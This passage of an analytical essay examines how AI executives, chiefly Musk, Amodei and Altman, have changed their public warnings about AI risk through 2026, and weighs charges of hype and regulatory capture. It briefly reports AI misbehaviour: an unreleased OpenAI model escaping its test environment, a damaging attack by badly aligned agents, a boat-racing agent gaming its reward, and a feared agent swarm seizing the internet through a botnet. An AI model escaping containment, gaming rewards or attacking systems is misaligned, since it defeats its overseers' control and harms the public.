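Musk gave a less personal explanation at the time. When a journalist asked in April 2016 about Zuckerberg calling his fears "hysterical", Musk wrote to an aide that no single company or person should control AI's power, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." He didn't mention Page. Page's insult may have strengthened his resolve, but the reasons in his emails are enough to explain the founding of OpenAI.

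The emails give less support to another of Musk's claims, that he "came up with the idea" for OpenAI. In the May 2015 exchange, Altman proposes a laboratory owned by a non-profit, and Musk agrees to talk about it. According to Roytburg, the two had discussed their fears for weeks before founding OpenAI, so one of them may have suggested the idea before that email.

### In what sense he was ignored

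People heard Musk's warning, since he addressed the governors in person and the press covered his remarks widely. If they ignored it, they either didn't believe it or didn't act on it.

He also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 and "really just wanted to warn him about AI". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked whether anyone else had claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Musk's testimony is weaker evidence of a warning than the dated posts and speeches. But Savitt's question doesn't show that Musk was wrong, since a private conversation may leave no public record.

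Altman was among those who believed Musk, or at least shared his fears, and he responded by proposing a new laboratory. That is a natural response for someone convinced that AI will be immensely powerful but not that anyone can stop it, so a warning can persuade people and still bring the danger closer.

Musk's claim that he was ignored is stronger on regulation. California and New York passed their transparency laws more than ten years after his first post. But by Amodei's account, even Anthropic didn't know in 2023 what form the danger would take, so legislators who did nothing in 2017 may have taken Musk seriously without having a good idea of what to do.

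He also once agreed to start a laboratory before making a public appeal. In June 2015 Altman suggested waiting until their project was under way to release a planned letter about regulation, and offered to leave Musk's name off it. "Agree on all," Musk replied. Altman may have been right that the letter would carry more weight once they had a laboratory. Still, they delayed it by choice, not because politicians had ignored them.

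Savitt asked Musk whether he had ever posted about AI regulation, and Musk couldn't remember offhand, according to Lopatto (2026), who live-blogged the trial. The answer was awkward for someone presenting himself as a champion of regulation, though his speech to the governors was a more serious effort than a post would have been. Savitt also asked whether Musk had raised AI safety with President Trump, whose former AI adviser David Sacks is an old PayPal colleague of Musk's. That question is a better test of Musk's complaint that leaders ignored him, because someone who says that should be using the access he has now.

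### When taking part is better than watching

Musk's reason for building AI depends on what would happen if he didn't. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *R* if a rival builds the decisive system first and *M* if Musk does, and his laboratory has a probability *q* of being first. Competing then lowers the overall risk by *q* × (*R* − *M*). But another competitor may also make everyone hurry, which adds some risk *d*. By this reasoning, he should compete only if *q* × (*R* − *M*) is larger than *d*.

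Suppose, with invented numbers, that *R* is 20%, *M* is 10% and *d* is one percentage point. If Musk has a 30% chance of getting there first, taking part lowers the risk by three points, which outweighs the one point added by the extra hurry. If his chance is only 5%, taking part lowers the risk by half a point and does more harm than good.

In 2018 Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that Tesla was the only path with any hope of competing with Google, and that even then the chance of being a counterweight was small. That December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without dramatic changes at "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI later raised far more money, so its success doesn't show that he was wrong. Despite his pessimism, Musk could still argue that a laboratory can do good without coming first, for example by showing that safer methods work or by giving its owner a say when companies negotiate.

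The argument also holds only if *M* is smaller than *R*, meaning that Musk's laboratory is safer than the alternatives. Two witnesses cast doubt on this when they described a February 2018 meeting where he told OpenAI's staff he was leaving. Brockman testified that Musk planned to pursue AI at Tesla without regard for safety and spoke of sheep dictating safety while the wolves did not, TechCentral.ie reported. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, said Musk wanted to move aggressively because he feared another company would reach AGI first and misuse it, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

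Achiam also testified that Musk called him a "jackass" for challenging this plan. Musk denied calling anyone a jackass but said he might have told someone, in a friendly way, not to be one. Lopatto wrote that Amodei, then at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a trophy that read "Never stop being a jackass for safety", but that the lawyers did not introduce it as evidence.

Both witnesses had reasons to favour OpenAI. Brockman was a defendant, and Achiam owns millions of dollars of its shares. But Achiam's testimony partly supports Musk by confirming that he feared what others would do with AGI. If Brockman is also right, that fear led Musk to abandon the caution that would have made his own laboratory preferable. When a developer reasons this way, its competitors have more reason to hurry.

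Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. When the lawyers asked why he hadn't made it a charity, he replied that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial. That is true, but it undermines his claim that OpenAI can't be safe because it seeks a profit. He could still argue that xAI is safer for some other reason, but its record makes that harder. Axios noted that xAI's Grok chatbot had posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children, which aren't catastrophic harms but don't suggest unusual care.

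### What the account leaves out

Musk's story explains why he joined OpenAI much better than why he left. In September 2017 he proposed that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of a for-profit OpenAI. He expected this to change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 members, leaving him about a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman replied a week later that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. They acknowledged that he said he didn't want this, but thought the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. Within ten minutes Musk told them to leave or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying.

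This email is better evidence than anything the witnesses said in 2026, because its senders still wanted to work with Musk and questioned Altman's motives in the same message. In court, Sutskever said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", Fortune (2026) reported. Altman went further, testifying that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI and have control of it pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That claim deserves more caution because it comes from a rival defending himself against a lawsuit.

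Musk has also simplified what OpenAI was meant to be. He told the jury that he wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source non-profit". But in January 2016 a correspondent warned him that publishing AI openly might increase the danger, and he forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup."

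The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May because Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide which account of him is right. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that he planned to appeal.

A sympathetic reader can accept all of this and still believe Musk's account. If he thought Google would be reckless with AGI and governments wouldn't step in, he had good reason to want control of a rival and to want it to move fast. Nothing in the emails suggests he was pretending to be afraid. On this reading, he gave up on non-profits in 2018 and on regulation at about the same time, which left xAI as his remaining option.

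Musk's version omits that he started building AI while he was still warning about it, sought control of the laboratory that was supposed to prevent any one person from controlling it, and now sells the technology he warns about. Axios reported that Savitt implied Musk's safety concerns grew whenever someone else was in charge. That is unfair to Musk in 2014 and 2015, when he gave away money and helped to start a non-profit, but it describes his conduct after 2017 rather well.

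The evidence supports the sceptical reading of Musk's later years, but it doesn't show that his early warnings were insincere. He did warn early, and governments did little in response. His failure to persuade them is at most part of the reason he builds AI, because he also trusted himself with it more than he trusted anyone else. Fortune reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told his lawyers during the trial that he was creating a company in the same field despite the risks, and that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". Sutskever and Brockman had raised much the same objection in 2017, when they still hoped to keep him.

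## Why executives say they became louder or quieter

Musk says he has been giving the same warning for twelve years. Dario Amodei, by contrast, asked for much more in 2026 than he had before, and he explained why as he went along. Sam Altman has become louder at some points since 2015 and quieter at others, but has explained only some of the changes himself.

An executive who becomes louder may have new evidence of danger, a more receptive audience, or a new opportunity to address the danger. If new evidence changed his mind, he may have meant his earlier, milder remarks. But if only the audience changed, he used to say less than he believed, and listeners can reasonably wonder whether he still does.

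### Amodei's larger requests in June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he and others who took the risks seriously expected AI to reshape policy as nuclear weapons had reshaped geopolitics. But people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something more like a consumer app or a cryptocurrency, and few policymakers or companies wanted to do much about it. He said Anthropic and many other safety advocates therefore asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on AI's effect on jobs. These were not enough, he wrote, but "have felt like all that was possible".

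He also wrote that nobody knew exactly what form the danger would take, so stricter laws might have failed to address it. This implies that asking for more would have been a mistake, whereas his first reason implies that he would have asked for more if anyone had been listening. He may have believed both, but his earlier requests were not a full statement of what he thought necessary.

By June, he said, the risks had become "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability showed that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He also said policymakers had become unusually willing to act, partly because of a public backlash against leaving AI unregulated. He now wanted mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

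His claim about new evidence is fairly credible because he had already written in January that much more significant action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and he asked for binding rules in June.

Mythos should have surprised other people more than it surprised Amodei, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event is three times as likely if AI is very dangerous as if it is fairly safe. After seeing the event, someone who gave the dangerous case a 20% chance should raise that to 43%, while someone who gave it 80% should raise that only to 92%. New evidence can therefore make a worried executive louder mainly by changing what his audience believes, so the two explanations Amodei gave in June are hard to separate.

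Officials were more ready to act. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the essay to 11 June. The next day, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its newest models. The requirement came too late to have prompted the essay, and it wasn't the testing system Amodei had asked for.

He was still holding back in June. He wrote that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need much tougher rules, but that people shouldn't get ahead of themselves.

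### What changed his mind about slowing down

Three months later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for pacing, which means slowing how fast AI improves, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Two things had convinced him that the industry should slow down.

One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster "since roughly this summer", mainly because it could increasingly help build its next generation. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He thought a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

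Unlike many warnings of catastrophe, this one includes a mechanism, a rough cost and a date. If a swarm can't do what he described by September 2027, he will have been too pessimistic. But his prediction will be hard to check, because if nobody builds such a swarm, its capabilities will remain untested.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for an industry slowdown on 6 September. On the same day, OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, as Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. The figure is self-reported, and a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a person's. Still, it supports Amodei's claim about self-improvement, and OpenAI, as a competitor, has no obvious reason to help him make his case.

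Amodei's two reasons, the attack and faster progress, explain why he had become more worried, but they don't address his earlier objection to slowing down. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on, and neither reason makes China more likely to cooperate.

Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought the companies could do this without giving up the American lead. In January he had already allowed for a slight slowdown that used up some of that lead, so his view of what was feasible changed less than the language of the two essays suggests.

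### Why he thought 2023 was too early

Amodei still thinks that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when the pause letter appeared. He always asked what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world, and couldn't deceive, manipulate or hack to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when they don't. He thinks that if slowing down now gave researchers even a year or two, they could greatly reduce the risk.

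This is a good argument about alignment research. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed the weak models and the strong ones by about the same amount. Researchers would have had six more months with models they could learn little from, but no more time between the first informative models and the first dangerous ones.

The argument is weaker for everything else that takes time. Amodei wrote in the same essay that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing". That was also true in 2023, and legislators can set up an agency, hire inspectors or negotiate with another government without first seeing a deceptive AI model. In June he had complained that policy moves slowly and that the first measures were at least a year behind the technology. An earlier pause might have helped policy catch up, but only if governments had used it, and by his own account hardly any of them wanted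 to.

The pause letter also answered his question by calling on developers to spend the six months on shared safety protocols. But developers might have written poor protocols for models they didn't yet understand. Amodei says this happened with some of Anthropic's rules.

### The commitments of November 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a possible US law and some steps Anthropic would take without one. He wrote that everything was happening faster and that it was time to go further, but he cited no new discovery as the reason. His argument was mostly about opportunity. He pointed out that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a voluntary White House accord had since recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

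The law would require a company to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic would wait 14 days, which he called an experiment and a "first small step". He said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

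Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic trains a new frontier model every 120 days and that each one lets its researchers work 50% faster than the last. If the researchers used the new model from the first day, they would make as much progress in 120 days as they would have made in 180 with the old one. A 14-day wait would reduce that to 173 days of progress, about 4% less, and a 75-day wait, the middle of the range he recommends for the law, would reduce it to 142.5, about 21% less. The 14-day wait could still be valuable if Anthropic used it to find out how the model behaves before giving it research to do.

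Anthropic also postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Amodei attributed this to higher standards for alignment and security, not to an incident. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

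This is a change from February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models got too far ahead of safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cited an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competitors had not stopped by November, so the same reasoning would also have counted against the delay. The two decisions are still compatible, because a delay of a few weeks sets a company back much less than an open-ended promise to stop.

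### Whether the commitments match the words

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was not impressed by Amodei's proposal. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had thought after the September essay that Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 km/h, but the November essay convinced him that the figure was closer to 85. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and calculated that a 14-day wait for each would give humanity 84 more days.

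Häggström's figure is generous, as he says, because he assumed that all progress would stop during each wait, whereas Anthropic's researchers can carry on with the previous model. In the example above, each wait sets them back by less than five days, so six would set them back by less than a month. But he left out the six-week delay, which would slow them more than all six waits combined in that example.

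His main objection is moral. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei disagrees about that duty, and he also believes Anthropic lowers the total risk by taking part, because other companies copy its safety practices. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't say what would persuade it of that, so it is hard to hold him to the promise.

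One mechanism he describes is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This gives Anthropic a reason to publicize even small commitments, since candidates can't be attracted by a practice they haven't heard of.

Zvi Mowshowitz called this a "cool dynamic" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but worried that candidates might praise whatever they thought would get them hired. He agreed with much of the proposed law, especially that it should leave states free to go further and companies liable for harm, but he considers what Anthropic counts as good practice "woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence and in return only gets other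 companies to copy a standard that is too low. He also said that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks very small.

In November, Amodei proposed that every company wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic took on voluntarily. That is hard to reconcile with his view in January that Anthropic should accept burdens on weaker evidence than a law would need. He has a reasonable explanation, which is that waiting hurts a company much less when its rivals have to wait too. But he left this out of his January argument, and it shows how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone.

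### Altman from 2015 to 2025

Altman started out much blunter than Amodei. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in May he told a Senate subcommittee that he feared the industry could do significant harm to the world. He also signed the extinction statement, which appeared two weeks later.

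OpenAI's documents from that year were also plain about the risks. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company said it would be delighted if those who considered the risks fictitious turned out to be right, but would "operate as if these risks are existential". Altman and two colleagues also called for oversight of systems more powerful than any existing technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

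By 2025 Altman sounded much calmer. *The Gentle Singularity* still warned about misalignment, but most of it was about abundance and how easily people adapt. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, he began with "widespread flourishing" and then warned that a small group might end up holding too much power, which is a serious danger but a different one from the threat to humanity's existence he had written about in 2015.

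Altman has said little about why his tone softened, so others have tried to explain it. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) described a company founded on fears about AGI that later came to see wide release as the safest course. That change explains OpenAI's product launches better than it explains Altman's tone, since he evidently didn't need to sound calm to defend releasing products. ChatGPT had already been public for about six weeks when he made the "lights out" remark, and he made the full case for gradual release in the same 2023 document that called for treating the risks as existential.

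The Axios article appeared after Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman replied with a list of the company's achievements, which Neowin reproduced in *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Their first point was that they had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities so that the world could better prepare. Believing that people have already heard the warning would be a respectable reason for becoming quieter, but neither man said it was his.

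Altman's comments about jobs come closest to explaining his dislike of gloom. According to gentic.news, which relied on someone else's summary, he called AI companies' "destroy all jobs" messaging terrible in a mid-2026 CNBC interview and said the industry had failed to explain how people would stay in control of their future. He was criticizing how the industry presents AI, which doesn't show whether he had become less worried about extinction.

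The political climate fits the timing better. According to Amodei, AI's opportunities had replaced its risks as the main influence on policy by 2025, and that is when Altman sounded calmest. But Amodei publicly opposed government policy in the same climate, so it can't have forced anyone to soften their warnings, though it may have made warnings less rewarding.

### Altman's agreement on pacing

In August 2026 Altman and Amodei still seemed to be on opposite sides. Altman said on a podcast that he worried about a few powerful companies controlling AI, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. Many people took this as a reference to Amodei. A month later Altman wrote that he agreed "with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

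Altman explained this change in a post on 14 September. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he named two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong, humanity losing control of its future and the concentration of power he had emphasized in April. He said that progress had accelerated sharply and that companies' earlier safety frameworks had focused on finished models. OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. He also said that pacing did not mean stopping.

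These are mainly claims about new evidence, and OpenAI had acted on some of it before Amodei's essay appeared. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused some frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Amodei therefore can't have persuaded OpenAI to start slowing down, but he may have given Altman an opportunity to speak publicly about the slowdown as part of an industry effort.

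A simple model shows why that could matter. Suppose a laboratory that slows down gains 3 points from added safety and loses 10 points from falling behind, but only if its main rival keeps going. If *p* is the probability that the rival will also slow down, slowing down is worthwhile when 3 is greater than 10 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 70%. A public call to slow down from the rival's chief executive raises *p*, even if it contains no new facts about AI.

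In the same post, Altman said companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. By 30 November he and Brockman put more weight on shared standards. They wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had hurt it competitively, and that the company often had to make safety decisions without knowing whether others followed comparable rules. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that Altman was excited about the next four years but had more reservations than before. Earlier that month he had said it would be "very bad" if the world and AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. He said nobody should keep moving as fast as OpenAI had since ChatGPT, but he didn't say OpenAI had been wrong to do so.

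His proposals are also less definite than his language. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that the November essay doesn't say where the first limit on superintelligence should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. Amodei was more specific, giving a number of days that people can criticize.

### The brief endorsements

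Musk endorsed Amodei's call with the words "Dario is right" but gave no reason. His reply to his own 2014 post suggests he didn't think he needed one, since he claims to have held this view all along.

Hassabis had less to explain because he had already proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown in his July essay, before Amodei's essay came out. By September, he could support the idea without being the only head of a major laboratory to do so.

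### Dates and rival explanations

| Change | What the speaker said prompted it | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei asks for binding rules (11 June) | Mythos Preview, announced in April | About two months |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown (12 September) | The Hugging Face attack, disclosed on 21 July | 53 days |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown (12 September) | Faster progress "since roughly this summer" | Up to about three months |
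| Altman explains his support for pacing (14 September) | Sharply faster progress | Unclear, because he gave no date |
| Amodei announces the 14-day wait (30 November) | AI advancing faster, with no particular event | Not measurable |

Every dated trigger came before the change it is supposed to explain. The 53-day gap also looks less like hesitation because Amodei relied on METR's investigation of the attack, which appeared only 17 days before his essay. But other events happened in the same months, some of them even closer in time to the changes.

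Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before the September essay, saying that executives sounded more sensible in the press than in private. Amodei may have wanted to answer him or to reassure staff who agreed with him. But Amodei probably didn't work out a three-step plan and a commitment to admit outside evaluators in a few days. Coxon could well have influenced when the essay appeared or how strongly Amodei worded it. The same evidence may also have prompted both the resignation and the essay.

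Political pressure partly overlaps with Amodei's own explanation, because in June he cited a more receptive audience. The timing fits political pressure less well in September, since the White House accord came 17 days after his essay. By November, with an accord in place and a law to argue for, politics and his stated reasons favoured the same choice.

The most awkward coincidence is the timing of Anthropic's stock market listing. The company went public on 19 November, according to UA.News, and Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. This order was convenient for a company selling shares, because investors bought their shares before they read about the delay. Yet Amodei had said publicly in September, ten weeks before the listing, that Anthropic should slow down. A chief executive who cared only about the share price would have had good reason not to say so, unless he thought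 the warning would make Anthropic's technology look more valuable.

OpenAI's statement came out a few hours after Amodei's, but it probably wasn't a hurried response, because that day was the anniversary of ChatGPT's launch and Pachocki had presented the idea of measuring progress by perplexity eight days earlier. OpenAI was preparing its own listing, so it also had investors to consider. But a wish to impress them doesn't easily explain why it paused its most capable models in September.

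## How executives answer the charge of hype or regulatory capture

Many critics think the timing of warnings and stock market listings is no coincidence. They suspect that executives talk about catastrophe because it is good for business, and they have two main theories about how. The first is hype, in which a warning advertises the product by implying that an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of useful commercial work. The second is regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation to serve its own interests. On this theory, warnings would lead to rules that the speaker's company can meet but its rivals can't.

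People often make both accusations at once, but the theories predict different behaviour.

| | If warnings are hype | If warnings are a bid for regulatory capture |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Around launches, funding rounds and listings | While legislators are drafting rules |
| Emphasis | How powerful the company's own models are | How dangerous rival or open models are |
| Preferred rules | Vague or distant ones that don't delay sales | Expensive ones that also bind small rivals |
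| Evidence against | Warnings that scare off investors or customers | Support for exemptions, or for rules that cost the company more than its rivals |

Hype and regulatory capture also conflict as strategies. A company that only wants to sell more has little reason to ask for an agency that could block its next model. Evidence against hype may therefore do nothing to rebut the charge of capture, and vice versa.

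### LeCun and Hassabis in 2023

LeCun made the charge of regulatory capture on X on 29 October 2023, three days before Britain's AI Safety Summit. In the post, which DailyAI reproduced, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "doing massive corporate lobbying". If they succeeded, he wrote, a few companies would control AI, which would itself be a catastrophe. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*, he feared that governments would regulate open-source AI "out of existence". He did count product regulation among the forces he trusted to keep AI in check.

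In a CNBC interview two days later, Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He described three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term difficulty of keeping AGI under control. He wanted to discuss regulation well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

Hassabis's answer shows why someone might want regulation without wanting to shut out competitors, but it doesn't address LeCun's fear. Hassabis called misuse a question of "proliferation" and "access", and restricting open models is an obvious way to limit access. LeCun worked for Meta, one of the largest companies publishing open models at the time. Both men were recommending policies that suited their employers, so pointing this out about either of them does little to settle the dispute.

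The ban LeCun feared had not happened by August 2026, when Meta released another open model. But he had predicted a ban only if the lobbying succeeded.

In his post, he told the person he was answering that they, along with Hinton and Bengio, were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research, but he did not accuse the three of lobbying. So even by his account, a warning from someone with no AI company to protect can help someone who has one.

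### Sacks, Clark and Amodei in 2025

Two years later the charge came from the White House. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In it he compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds they are clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find real creatures.

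Clark described himself as optimistic about the technology and "deeply afraid" of it. He recalled an AI that he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in December 2016. Trained to win points in a boat-racing game, it drove its boat in circles, hitting walls and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. He thought language models had essentially the same problem. He also cited signs that Anthropic's newest model was increasingly aware of being a tool, and the growing amount of code that AI systems were contributing to their successors.

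Critics can find hype in Clark's speech, in which he called the new model "excellent at coding" moments before saying he was sure it was coming to life. They can also point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" as a sign of political strategy. But his request fits poorly with the charge of regulatory capture, because he urged people who were anxious about jobs, children's safety or misaligned AI to force companies like his to publish information on those subjects.

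David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

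Amodei published his response on 21 October. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, made four points against the charge of capture:

- Anthropic works with tens of thousands of startups, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".
- SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
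- Anthropic would rather have one federal standard than a patchwork of state laws, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.
- It had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

The point about customers is convincing for startups that build products on Claude. It doesn't cover startups that want to train a competing model, which are the ones a company practising regulatory capture would try to stop.

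Much of the rest of the statement was about how well Anthropic got on with the government. Amodei mentioned a $200 million defence agreement, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI plan. He said almost nothing about the other half of Sacks's accusation. He didn't mention Clark or catastrophic risk, or explain why fear might be appropriate. He may have thought an argument about startups was easier to win than one about catastrophic risk, but his statement gave people who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger no reason to change their minds.

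### Altman's bomb shelter

Altman, whom LeCun had accused in 2023, made a similar charge against Anthropic in April 2026, soon after it restricted access to Mythos. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, a Romanian summary of a Business Insider article, reported his remarks on the Core Memory podcast. He said it was incredible marketing for a company to announce that it had built a bomb, was about to drop it on you, and would sell you a shelter for $100 million if it chose you as a customer.

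He made the charge of hype and came close to alleging regulatory capture. He said some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify that. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate and that companies would have to release very dangerous models differently.

The joke is unfair about the money, because Anthropic had promised the Mythos partners and other participants up to $100 million in usage credits, though a company that came to rely on the model might well pay for it later. The joke was also harder to defend by September, when OpenAI was giving selected organizations early access to its own model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. Altman also backed Amodei's call to slow down, saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to CoinGape's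 *Anthropic CEO Calls to Slow Frontier Model Development Amid ‘AI Doomsday’ Concerns*. Perhaps the evidence of danger had become stronger since April, or perhaps OpenAI found restrictions more reasonable when the model was its own.

### Who gains from slowing down

The argument over slowing down began before Amodei's September essay. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public just days earlier. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine and said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement'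 hype train". Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about whether it had overstated what its systems could do. A week later, The New Republic mocked Amodei for having a plan to keep the products that were making him rich from wiping everyone out.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September and Altman and Musk agreed, the question of who would gain became much more prominent. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggested the answer might involve the November midterm elections and the coming listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules.

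Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a third charge, that talk of existential risk was once again distracting from present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people. The report also listed hacking incidents among the subjects that the companies would rather avoid. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, in which he gives the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down and says that Anthropic had similar, less severe incidents. Shoker's point about military AI is stronger, because Amodei does not answer it in his argument for pacing.

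Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson for OpenAI, pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". OpenAI's reply is better because it points to a sacrifice the company made. A company seeking regulatory capture would also have a long record of calling for regulation.

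Governments also suspected a plot, but disagreed about whom it would help. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Share prices offer a rough test of the hype theory. Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, reported that an index of AI-related companies fell by 2.98% on 14 September, the first day of trading after Amodei's essay. SoftBank, OpenAI's largest investor, fell by 10.72%, and the memory chip maker SK Hynix by 6.35%, while Nvidia hardly moved. If the essay was meant to make investors more enthusiastic about AI, it failed that day. But Anthropic wasn't listed yet, so these prices don't reflect what investors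 thought of Anthropic itself, which might gain from looking like the responsible company in a frightening industry.

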